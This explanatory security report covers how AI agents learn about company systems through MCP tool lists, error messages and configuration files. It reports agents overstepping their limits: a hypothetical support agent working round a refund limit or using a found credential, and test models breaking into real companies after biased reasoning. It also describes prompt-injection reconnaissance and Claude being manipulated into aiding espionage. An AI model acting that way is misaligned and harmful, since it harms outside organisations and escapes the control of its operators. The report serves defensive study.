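# How AI agents discover tools and systems through the Model Context Protocol, and how to limit what they can find

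## What does an agent learn when it connects to an MCP server?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. A tool is any function the software offers the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or issuing a refund. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and outside data. Any application that supports MCP can use any service that supports it, so developers don't have to write a separate connector for each pairing of application and service.

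MCP is now widely used infrastructure. According to the project's release announcement of 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Package counts usually include automated builds, so the figure is a poor guide to the number of users. The version released that day is still current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) set out a plan in November for two releases a year, with the next cycle only beginning.

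A model doesn't know in advance which tools a company has given it, so its software has to fetch a list using a standard request defined by MCP. The list makes the agent useful, but it also describes part of the company's systems. An agent that an outsider has manipulated, or that pursues its task too eagerly, can use that description too.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The Model Context Protocol (2026) architecture guide defines three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is a program that offers tools and data. The client is a component inside the host that connects to one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients. A program is called a server wherever it runs. Servers on the user's own computer typically serve a single client, while remote servers serve many.

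The host's clients receive information from the server, and the host passes some or all of it to the model as text. The model never contacts the server directly, so the host forwards any tool calls the model writes.

Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This protects the user from a server that tries to read more than it needs, but the agent can still see across servers because the host combines the material from all of them.

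An invented company, Marrowby, will serve as the example from here on. Marrowby sells appointment-booking software to dental practices and runs a support agent that answers customers' questions. The agent's host connects to three servers:

- a helpdesk server with 6 tools
- a billing server with 5 tools, among them `read_invoice` and `issue_refund`
- a code-hosting server with 9 tools, which somebody added so that the agent could check whether a complaint matched a known bug

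That makes 20 tools in all. The support agent learned how Marrowby deploys its software, though nobody had decided it should, because that information came with its access to bug reports.

### Discovery, step by step

Clients and servers exchange messages in the JSON-RPC 2.0 format. A request has an identifier, a method name and usually some parameters; the response repeats the identifier and adds a result or an error. Since July the protocol has been stateless, so every request carries its own protocol version and client capabilities, and the server handles each one independently. In older versions, a connection began with a handshake and could keep a session open. The Model Context Protocol changelog records the removal of both.

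Every server must support the **`server/discover`** request, though clients may skip it. The response contains the protocol versions the server accepts, its broad capabilities (tools, resources, prompts) and normally the name and version of its software. The Ruby kit's page on Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* shows that the response can also include instructions, which are plain-language guidance for the model. Marrowby's billing server might include a sentence about invoices and refunds for British and European customers. The response does not list individual tools.

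The server reports its own name, and the protocol doesn't verify it. The specification page, Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), advises against relying on the name for security decisions. Blocking the request would hide very little, because the request is optional and a client can go straight to the list of tools.

**`tools/list`.** This request needs no parameters beyond the standard metadata. It has no search term and no field for a purpose, so in effect it asks for everything. A server that offers tools must answer with the set "currently available to the requesting client", in the words of the Model Context Protocol tools page, and that set may depend on the caller's authorisation, a possibility that a later section takes up. Here is a response from Marrowby's billing server, shortened to two of its five tools:

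```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "read_invoice",
        "title": "Read invoice",
        "description": "Return one invoice from the EU or UK ledger.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "invoice_id": {
              "type": "string",
              "description": "For example MB-2026-004417"
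            }
          },
          "required": ["invoice_id"]
        }
      },
      {
        "name": "issue_refund",
        "title": "Issue refund",
        "description": "Refund an invoice to the original card. Amounts above 200 go to the finance queue.",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "invoice_id": { "type": "string" },
            "amount": { "type": "number" },
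            "reason": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["duplicate", "outage", "goodwill"]
            }
          },
          "required": ["invoice_id", "amount", "reason"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 300000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

Each entry in `tools` is a tool definition. The `name` identifies the tool in later calls, and the `title` is for display to people. The `description` explains what the tool does and when to use it. The `inputSchema` gives each argument's name and type, whether the caller must supply it, and sometimes its permitted values. The full specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, also allows icons, an `outputSchema` that describes the structure of results, and annotations, which are hints about behaviour (for instance, that the tool only reads data). Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come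 from a trusted server.

Developers write these fields to help a model choose well, and a more helpful definition usually discloses more. One sample in the specification is a tool called `execute_sql`, with the description "Execute SQL on Google Cloud Spanner" and a parameter for the region. Anyone who reads that definition learns, without running a query, which database product is in use, that the tool accepts free-form queries, and that the deployment has regions.

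A server with many tools can split its list into pages. It sets the page size and attaches a `nextCursor`, an opaque marker that the client sends back to get the next page. Paging makes long lists manageable but doesn't limit what a client can find, since the client can keep requesting pages until the server stops sending a cursor. In practice there is often only one page, because the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK returns the full list by default.

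The last two fields in the example concern caching. `ttlMs` is how long, in milliseconds, a client may treat the list as fresh, here five minutes. `cacheScope` marks whether different users may share a stored copy ("public") or it belongs to one authorisation context ("private"). The defaults are zero milliseconds and "private", according to the *Caching hints* page for the Model Context Protocol's Python kit.

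After receiving the servers' lists, the host decides what the model gets to read. In the usual arrangement, which the architecture guide describes, the host merges the tools from every connected server into a single registry for the model. Two servers may both have a tool called `search`, so the specification recommends distinguishing them, for example by adding a prefix with an identifier for each server. It advises against using the name a server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one. MCP doesn't dictate how an application manages its model's context (the text the model has before it), and hosts differ. Simple hosts load every definition at the start of each conversation, while others use deferred loading, which keeps definitions out of the context until the model searches for them.

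The Model Context Protocol's *client best practices* guide suggests switching to deferred loading once definitions reach some threshold, such as 1% to 5% of the context window. If each of Marrowby's 20 definitions took 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), they would take up 4,000 tokens, or 2% of a 200,000-token window. Marrowby's host could reasonably load them all upfront or defer loading. The guide bases this choice on cost and performance.

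The list can also change during a conversation. A client may subscribe to notices that a server's tools have changed. When it receives one, it normally fetches the list again, so the model has a current list without anyone restarting the agent.

When the model decides to use a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments, and the host sends them to the right server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs the tool, and the host adds the result to the conversation. The name must match the listed one exactly. If the server has no such tool, it returns an "Unknown tool" error. If the tool exists but the call fails, the server can return an explanation. According to the specification, the explanation is meant to help the model correct its next try. The agent can also learn about the system from these explanations. For example, if a refund fails with a message about the limit for support accounts,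 the agent learns the limit and that other kinds of account exist.

The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It makes no equivalent recommendation for requests to list tools.

Servers can also offer resources, which are data such as files or a database's schema, and prompts, which are reusable templates that a user can pick from a menu. Each has its own list request. An entry in the resource list gives an address and a name, and may add a description, a file type and a size, all before anyone opens the resource. The Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) page lets the host application decide how resources reach the model, whereas the protocol's designers intended the model to find and use tools by itself. A tool's result may also contain links to resources that no list includes.

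### What 20 definitions reveal about Marrowby

Someone who obtained only the 20 definitions could draw the inferences in the table without running any tool. Those inferences rest on details that Marrowby's fictional developers had good reasons to include in the descriptions and schemas.

| Server | Tools | What the definitions disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk (6) | `search_tickets`, `read_ticket`, `reply_to_ticket`, `close_ticket`, `escalate_ticket`, `read_customer` | Customer records include a contact name, an email address and a plan level. Escalations go to queues called billing, security and legal. |
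| Billing (5) | `read_invoice`, `list_invoices`, `issue_refund`, `change_plan`, `read_payment_status` | The company keeps separate EU and UK ledgers. Software can pay money out, and refunds above 200 go to the finance queue. |
| Code hosting (9) | `list_repositories`, `search_code`, `read_file`, `list_commits`, `list_members`, `read_issue`, `create_issue`, `open_pull_request`, `run_deployment` | The support agent's connection includes tools that read source code and propose changes to it. Deployment targets have the names staging, production-eu and production-uk. |

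Some of this is almost useless to an outsider. If the code-hosting server is a vendor's standard product, the vendor has probably already published the nine definitions. An outsider would mainly learn that Marrowby has connected that product to an agent that reads messages from the public. The definitions Marrowby's own staff wrote reveal more. If invoices are numbered in sequence, even the sample invoice number suggests that the company had sent at least 4,417 invoices by some point in 2026.

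The entries reveal more together than any one does alone. Matching argument names show which output fits which input, so a reader can follow a ticket to a customer, then to an invoice, then to a refund. Someone who had never worked at Marrowby could work out how an incoming message leads to an outgoing payment, and at what threshold finance gets involved. They could also trace the steps from a bug report to production.

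The definitions contain no customer names, invoices or code. They also don't need to contain passwords or access keys, because a host can store those and add them when it forwards a call. Marrowby's payroll system doesn't appear because it has no MCP server. Each definition is only a developer's description, so `run_deployment` may fail every time this agent calls it, or its description may be two years out of date.

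### When listing becomes reconnaissance

In computer security, enumeration means systematically listing what exists, such as tools, data sources, services or accounts. Reconnaissance means gathering information about systems to choose later actions against them. Every MCP host that loads its tools is enumerating them. Whether this is also reconnaissance depends on how someone uses the result.

Suppose a customer writes to Marrowby about a duplicate charge. The host has fetched the lists, and the model reads the definitions, picks `read_invoice`, confirms the duplicate and calls `issue_refund`, as the system's builders intended. Now suppose a ticket contains a prompt injection, which is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. The planted instructions are to work out which of the agent's tools can move money or change code, and to put the answer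 in its reply. The list requests are identical in both cases, and the second ticket may not lead to a new request at all, because the definitions were in the model's context before it arrived.

The server can't distinguish between the two based on the request, which contains a method name, a protocol version, the client's capabilities, perhaps a credential, and usually an unverified client name. If the host uses a stored copy of the list, the server receives no request. So an alarm on every `tools/list` request would mostly flag agents starting work, and blocking the request would stop ordinary clients from finding their tools.

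An agent might also gather information about a company's systems to get past a control even when nobody has planted malicious text. For example, if it can't complete a refund because the amount is too high, it might look through its other tools for a workaround and find `change_plan`, which could produce a credit of the same size. The finance team would be right to object to this search.

### Listed, visible, callable, reachable

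It is easy to say that an agent "has" a tool and mean several different things. Four words keep them apart:

- *Listed*: the server returns the tool's definition to the client.
- *Visible*: the host places the definition in the text the model reads.
- *Callable*: the server executes the tool if a call arrives.
- *Reachable*: the agent can get at the underlying system by any route, inside MCP or outside it.

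When a host uses deferred loading, some listed tools are not visible to the model. Marrowby's host might fetch all 20 definitions and show the model only the 6 for the helpdesk. The other 14 would be listed but not visible, at least until the model searched for them.

A tool can be visible without being callable. Suppose the host stores the billing tool list at 10:00 and treats it as fresh for five minutes, but Marrowby withdraws `issue_refund` from the server at 10:01. Until 10:05, the host may keep showing the model that tool, and a call to it will produce the "Unknown tool" error. A change notice can prompt the host to update the list sooner, but only if the client subscribed, and the protocol does not guarantee delivery. Fetching a new list also does not erase what the model wrote about the old tool earlier in the conversation.

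An agent can also use tools that don't appear in its list. The integration company MuleSoft documents a policy for its gateway, a program that sits between clients and servers and can filter lists and block calls. When a client asks for the list, the gateway fetches the real catalogue and replaces it with two general tools, one that searches the catalogue and one that invokes a tool from it, plus any tools the administrator has chosen to keep on display. The number of entries in a list is therefore a bad measure of what an agent can do, because a client that sees only two may still be able to use the tools behind them.

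A system can be reachable even when none of its MCP tools are callable, because the agent may have another route to it. Suppose Marrowby later disconnects the code-hosting server. The server's nine tools disappear and can no longer be called. But the host also gives the agent a command line on a machine where a developer is still signed in to the code-hosting service, so the agent can still read the repositories from there.

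## What else can reveal systems to an agent, and why does that knowledge matter?

Marrowby's support agent could still read the repositories after all nine code-hosting tools were removed from its list, because it had a command line. Agents can also learn about systems from tool descriptions, lists of documents, error messages, configuration files and passwords left where they can read them. Most of these disclosures result from something a developer did to make the agent work better.

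### Descriptions, resources and suggestions

A developer who wants the model to choose correctly between two customer databases will probably name both in the tool descriptions. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, calls the use of such details "Tool Manifest Reconnaissance" (a manifest is a server's set of tool definitions). In one scenario, a description contains the internal network address of a customer database. In another, the sample value for a file-reading tool is the path of a system file, which suggests that the tool can read far more than one project's folder. The entry relies on invented scenarios like these and gives no figure for how common the problem is. Its remedies include deleting sample values that could leak data, which does little harm if the model can choose the tool without them.

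Argument options can be more informative than descriptions. A tool can still run with a description that is years out of date, but calls will fail unless its list of permitted values is roughly right. Marrowby's `run_deployment` accepts three targets, so its definition is a fairly reliable list of where the company's software runs.

Resources disclose systems in a similar way. A server can offer a database's schema as a resource to help the model write correct queries. The schema lists tables and columns, so an agent that reads it learns what data the company keeps about its customers without opening any records. A server can also offer a resource template, which is an address with a blank in it, such as `file:///{path}`. An optional feature called completion suggests values for the blank. Model Context Protocol's *Completion* (2026) page compares the feature to the suggestions a code editor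 shows while a programmer types. The client sends the first few letters, and the server returns up to 100 matches, sometimes with the total number of matches.

Suppose Marrowby's helpdesk server had a template for looking up each dental practice's documents. The suggestions would be the names of Marrowby's customers, and the count could show how many it has. The specification requires implementations to prevent "completion-based information disclosure" and to limit the rate of requests, but lets developers decide how. Because the feature is meant for people filling in forms, a model can use it only if its host passes the requests on, but someone who connects with their own client can send them directly.

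Tool results can include links to background material when it becomes relevant. For example, a ticket about an outage might link to the engineers' incident report. The resource list may omit such links, so an administrator who reviews the whole list can still miss resources the agent may come across.

### Error messages

When a call fails, the explanation that helps the model correct it may come straight from the server's code. According to the official TypeScript kit's Model Context Protocol documentation, the kit passes the message of an exception (the error a program raises when something goes wrong) to the model as text.

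Programmers usually write exceptions for other programmers, though, and a message that helps them find a fault may contain a file path or a database address. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, reports that some servers return internal paths, component versions, and stack traces, which show the chain of functions running when the failure occurred. An attacker can match the version numbers against published flaws. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of where defences against MCP attacks belong, classes the exploitation of such debugging details as "server code leakage".

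Even a refusal with no technical detail can give something away. Suppose Marrowby adds a sixth tool to its billing server, `write_off_debt`, for the finance team only. The server leaves it out of the support agent's list. Someone holding the support agent's credential then tries two names:

| Tool named in the call | Server's answer | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
| `write_off_debt` | Forbidden. This operation needs the permission `billing:write-off`. | The tool exists, and so does a permission with this name. |
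| `erase_debt` | Unknown tool | The server has no tool with this name. |

The server has refused both calls and protected the ledger. But it has also confirmed that the hidden tool exists, because a call to a nonexistent tool would have produced the other response.

Marrowby could close this gap by giving the second answer in both cases, but the form has to match as well as the wording. According to its Model Context Protocol page, the official Python kit returns "Unknown tool" inside an ordinary tool result, whereas a server that follows MCP's authorisation rules refuses a caller who lacks permission with an HTTP 403 error. Anyone comparing the two responses could tell them apart by their form alone.

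The standard refusal is deliberately informative. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that the server label the error "insufficient_scope" and name the scopes (named permissions attached to an access token) that the operation needs. The client can then request those permissions when it needs them, instead of requesting everything at the start. If Marrowby disguises the refusal, a finance employee whose token lacks the right scope will see "Unknown tool" and may report a bug.

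Websites have long faced the same choice. GitHub's *Troubleshooting the REST API* explains that a request for a private repository without proper authentication gets a 404, "Not Found", rather than a 403, "Forbidden", to avoid confirming that the repository exists. MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, leaves the decision to the server's owner. Marrowby could use both replies, returning "Unknown tool" to callers who could never get the permission and the informative refusal to finance staff who could.

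This leak matters more when the names are easy to guess. On a billing server, `write_off_debt` is easier to guess than an internal codename. A host that checks each call against the list it fetched would also stop the model from sending guesses, but outsiders using their own client could skip that check.

Resources raise the same issue. A server must report a missing resource as an error, not as an empty result, because an empty result could also mean that the resource exists but has no content, according to the Model Context Protocol page on resources. This rule is convenient for most developers, but it makes a resource harder to hide, because "forbidden" and "not found" will be easy to tell apart unless the server deliberately answers both in the same way.

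### Configuration files, credentials and general tools

Before a host can request any server's list, it needs to know which servers to contact, and it often gets this from a configuration file. According to the *AI Agent Configuration* entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, such files define an agent's tools, its credentials for outside services and its standing instructions. A file can therefore name servers that an agent reading it has never connected to. If a Marrowby developer saved such a file in a repository, the support agent could open it with `read_file` and learn that the developers' own agents use a customer database.

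The file may also contain credentials. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* examines a sample configuration for Jira, a product for tracking work, in which access tokens and usernames are stored in plain text. Secure stores exist for such secrets, but MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) data file attributes the habit of using less protected places to convenience and ease of deployment. A secret's name can reveal a system even if nobody uses the secret. One entry in the Jira sample is named `CONFLUENCE_API_TOKEN`, so a reader can infer that the company probably uses Confluence, a product for shared documents.

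Credentials also appear outside configuration files. Under MCP's authorisation rules, servers that run on the user's machine should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program inherits when it starts. If the agent's command line shares that environment, the agent can read those credentials. It can also find others through ordinary tools. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* lists document stores, code repositories, email and note-taking programs among the places to look. At Marrowby, `search_tickets` would find any password that a customer had pasted into a support request.

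A credential for a cloud account can reveal more than one service, because the functions that let administrators list cloud resources work for anyone who holds the right credential. ATLAS includes this as "Cloud Service Discovery", which covers listing the services, applications and policies that an identity can access. An agent with such a credential can map the company's systems even if none of them is an MCP server.

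General-purpose tools remove most of the remaining limits. An agent can use a shell (a program that runs typed commands) to learn almost anything about the machine the shell runs on, whereas `read_invoice` gives it only one kind of information. Developers like general tools because one can replace dozens of narrow ones. A tool that fetches web pages can be just as broad, since the server makes the request from its own place in the network. Syed warns that, without checks on the destination, such a tool can reach internal services closed to the public internet, including the cloud service that issues credentials to machines. A server that operates a browser may use a person's own browser profile, which gives it access to every site where that person is signed in.

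Shen and colleagues cite an analysis by the software company Docker in which 33% of MCP tools allowed unrestricted network access. This suggests that many developers leave network access open unless they have a reason to restrict it, though the figure doesn't show how many of those tools ran on a network with anything worth finding.

### Three parties who could use the map

An outsider can query a server directly, without AI. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide for security testers, notes that an MCP server is a web API and accepts requests from any client that can send them. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and Syed reports that some servers answer tool calls without checking who is calling. Others that use protocol versions from before July answer list requests before the opening handshake finishes, which can skip the access checks tied to it.

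The security company Akamai describes an MCP server's lists as "a searchable catalog of your attack surface". Akamai sells protection against this kind of attack, but the description fits a server that answers everyone. Requiring a login hides most of this information, though the standard response to a request without a token can still list the scopes the caller needs. An outsider also sees only one server at a time and none of the files on the host's machine.

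Someone who steers another person's agent by prompt injection can see more. The agent has already logged in, so a login requirement doesn't stop the attacker, and its host has usually merged the tool definitions from every server. HiddenLayer's *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters* describes a test in which one manipulated tool definition led Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now long out of date, to output the names of tools on all the connected servers. The attacker in that test controlled a tool the agent was using. A stranger who writes to Marrowby's helpdesk starts from a weaker position. The stranger's text has to overcome the model's training to resist such instructions, and the agent needs a way to send the answer back, which Marrowby's agent has in `reply_to_ticket`.

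An agent may also discover systems while pursuing its task. Suppose the support agent needs a customer's payment history and the billing server is down. It finds the billing database's address in the error message, looks for a configuration file that mentions the same address, and tries the credential in that file. Each step is a sensible way to get past an obstacle, but together they take the agent into a database that nobody meant it to use. The information about the systems never leaves the company, so keeping the tool list secret from outsiders would not have helped. To prevent this, Marrowby would have had to keep the address out of the error message or the credential out of the file.

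### How MITRE ATLAS classifies this knowledge

ATLAS groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve. One of those aims is "Discovery", which means learning about the environment in order to decide what to do next. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, technique AML.T0084, covers three ways of learning about an agent: opening the dashboard where people configure it, reading its configuration files, or simply asking it what tools it has. MITRE originally divided the technique into three sub-techniques and added a fourth, Call Chains, in March 2026:

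- **Embedded Knowledge (AML.T0084.000)** is about the data an agent can read. MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* entry mentions customer data, internal policies and even credentials. At Marrowby it would mean the ticket archive and the two ledgers.
- **Tool Definitions (AML.T0084.001)** is about the actions an agent can take, such as `issue_refund`.
- **Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002)** is about what sets an agent off. MITRE's *Activation Triggers* entry gives incoming email as an example and warns that an attacker could use a trigger from outside. Any customer can start Marrowby's agent by writing to support.
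- **Call Chains (AML.T0084.003)** is about paths through an agent's software that lead from a user's input, or the model's output, to a function that executes code.

MITRE's *Tool Definitions* entry explains why knowing an agent's tools is valuable to an attacker. The tools show what actions are possible through the agent and what else it can reach. They may include access to a document store, or a way to get data out, such as sending email. The attacker can then pick the agents that offer "the greatest value or opportunity for attack".

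Knowing which tools each agent has helps an attacker choose a target. Suppose Marrowby runs ten agents and an attacker has time to write a convincing injection for only one. The support agent is the most useful target because it reads messages from strangers, can look up customer records and can send replies outside the company. An attacker who had seen all ten tool lists would identify it within a minute. Without them, the attacker might work for a week on an agent that books meeting rooms.

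ATLAS grades each technique by the evidence for it. AML.T0084 and its four sub-techniques all have the middle grade, "Demonstrated", and Cloud Service Discovery has the top grade, "Realized". ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, so a team that works only from these entries could overlook an overzealous agent that explores without an adversary directing it.

### The objection that tool lists are not secret

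Many developers would say none of this is worth hiding. Vendors publish their tool definitions because customers need them, and open-source projects publish everything. Security engineers also have an old rule that a system should stay safe even if an attacker knows how it works. If an attacker can do harm simply by learning that `issue_refund` exists, the fault is in whatever lets the attacker call it.

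OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, takes roughly this position in its own threat model. Its *Discovery (AML.TA0008)* page considers an attacker who asks the agent what tools it has. The page lists no specific protection and rates the residual risk (the risk left after existing protections) "Low - tools are generally documented". Since OpenClaw has no protections here, the rating depends entirely on the claim that the tools are public. That is a good argument for OpenClaw's own tools, because anyone can read the project's code. The same page rates the risk of extracting data from a conversation as medium, and it still recommends considering controls on which tools are visible.

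MITRE and OpenClaw are partly answering different questions. OpenClaw considers what a tool does, which public documentation explains anyway, while MITRE considers which agents have the tool. A vendor's documentation doesn't disclose that, as with Marrowby's code-hosting product.

People learn little of value by discovering a public weather tool. The sample tool in the Model Context Protocol specification, `get_weather`, takes one argument, a location. An outsider who lists it learns only what they could find on the provider's website, and an attacker who finds it on someone's agent can use it only to get forecasts. The sample marks its tool list "public", which allows different users to share a stored copy. OpenClaw's rating seems right for this tool, provided that its error messages don't contain the server's file paths.

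Now suppose Marrowby gives its payroll system an MCP server for the finance team's agent. The description of one tool, `change_bank_details`, says that changes made after the 24th take effect the following month, and that only changes to directors' accounts need a second approval. Marrowby has never published any of this, so the reason for OpenClaw's low rating doesn't apply.

An outsider who obtained that definition could exploit it without calling the tool. A fraudster could email the payroll clerk on the 23rd, posing as an employee with a new bank account, and know that one person's approval would be enough. Someone planning a prompt injection would learn that the finance agent is worth targeting. The agent itself, asked to sort out a bounced salary payment, might find the tool and change an account number when it should have checked with the employee first.

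The objection still holds for the call itself. If the payroll server checks the caller's permission every time, an outsider who knows the whole definition can't use it to change an account. The check does much less against an attacker who steers the finance agent, because that agent has the permission. It also doesn't stop the email to the clerk. Marrowby could make that email harder to write by taking the approval rule out of the description and enforcing it in the server's code, where the model doesn't need to read it.

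## Has this kind of mapping happened in practice?

AI agents have mapped other people's systems for spies and, by accident, during safety tests. In the best-documented cases, they scanned networks rather than reading a victim's MCP tool list. Researchers have also found thousands of MCP servers that return their tool lists to anyone who requests them, including a few that also return customer records.

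### An espionage campaign with MCP as its toolkit

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

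The group set up its own MCP servers, which let Claude run commands on remote machines, operate a browser, analyse code and check whether a suspected weakness was real. Most of the programs behind those servers were ordinary open-source security tools. The tool lists in this campaign therefore described the attackers' own tools, which Claude used to map the victims' networks. Hiding its own MCP tools would not have protected a victim from this reconnaissance, and a victim with no MCP servers was just as exposed.

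A human operator named a target, and Claude then did most of the reconnaissance unaided, working on several targets at once. In one successful intrusion, it found internal services, mapped the network across several address ranges and identified the valuable systems, including databases. Against other targets, it catalogued hundreds of services and endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests). Once an operator had approved the use of stolen credentials, Claude tried them on internal systems and worked out which credential opened which service, which showed the attackers what they could reach.

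Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work (the individual technical steps). People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. We can't tell from it how many of the intrusions would have failed without AI.

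The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A request to list a network's services is routine in a real security test, so the purpose was hard to judge from any one task.

Claude often overstated its findings when mapping systems and occasionally made some up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. This weakness is not a reliable defense, since the campaign used a 2025 model and an attacker can test a credential in seconds.

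Outsiders can verify little of this account. Anthropic names no victims, and it could see only what the group did with Claude.

### Test runs that reached real companies

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. It had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic began the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had left a test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

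The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment. The prompts set no limits on where to look.

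One of the models, an internal research model, scanned roughly 9,000 targets. According to a fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September, the model had been working on its assigned machine as intended until the test environment shut that machine down, as it was set to do after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was a complete replica. It then scanned the addresses around its old target and mistook the machines it found for other competitors' exercises. The machines belonged to unrelated companies, and the model broke into some of them. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

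The other two incidents involved less mapping. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

The research model behaved much like the Marrowby agent that couldn't reach the billing server and went looking for the database. It met an obstacle, searched for a way round it and took what it found as permission. However, Marrowby's agent is there to answer customers, while the research model was told to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

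#### What caused the incidents

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It revised that view in September, blaming both the misconfiguration that had let the models out and two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

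To test for bias, Anthropic took the evidence the research model had gathered about whether the internet was real and showed it, piece by piece, to a separate copy of the model. The copy judged that 66% of the pieces pointed to the real internet, while the research model had judged only 31% that way during the original run. Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model recognised the real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky.

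In another replay, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. It seems to have scanned its neighbours partly because it had no way to quit. A simple precaution would be to let Marrowby's agent pass a ticket to a person whenever a server is down, which would give it less reason to explore.

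The lack of limits in the prompts probably mattered too. The researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with an added reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. In August it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. A much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar severity. The same outside company had built the environments for all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not four independent model failures. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents,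 but the supply chain doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a target it had recognised as a real company.

An agent can also go wrong on the internet without a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

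This explanation of the causes comes from Anthropic. Irregular told Axios in July that it was still investigating (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring about METR's tests but doesn't help explain why Anthropic's went wrong.

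In all these cases, the agents had a network path to the systems they attacked. Shorter tool lists would have made little difference if that path had stayed open, so this report discusses network isolation separately later.

### How many servers list their tools to strangers

Suppose Marrowby put its billing server on the public internet and forgot to require a login. Anyone who found the address could request the list and read about the two ledgers and the refund threshold. Researchers count servers like this by collecting likely addresses, sending each an MCP message and recording which respond.

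In an early count in 2025, researchers at the security company Knostic used Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, and found 1,862 MCP servers. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* calls this total low and takes it as a sign that few organisations had adopted MCP yet. The researchers checked 119 of the servers by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without asking for a login. This result is less surprising given that the search selected servers that had already answered an anonymous initial request, so servers that refused such requests were unlikely to be in the sample.

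A year later the numbers were much larger. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems, reports that its scan had found 12,520 MCP services at 8,758 addresses as of 28 April 2026. Of those services, 11,379 offered at least one tool. Judging by the tools' names, 687 services offered direct control of a computer, such as running commands. Censys read the tool lists but didn't call any tools, so it can't tell how many worked.

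*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of servers are open by counting the closed ones too. The researchers started with 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines and kept the 7,973 that responded as live MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication. Another 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and the remaining 30% or so used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without knowing their password. The researchers checked a random sample of 100 servers by hand and found one false positive.

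They also looked at a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, which its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

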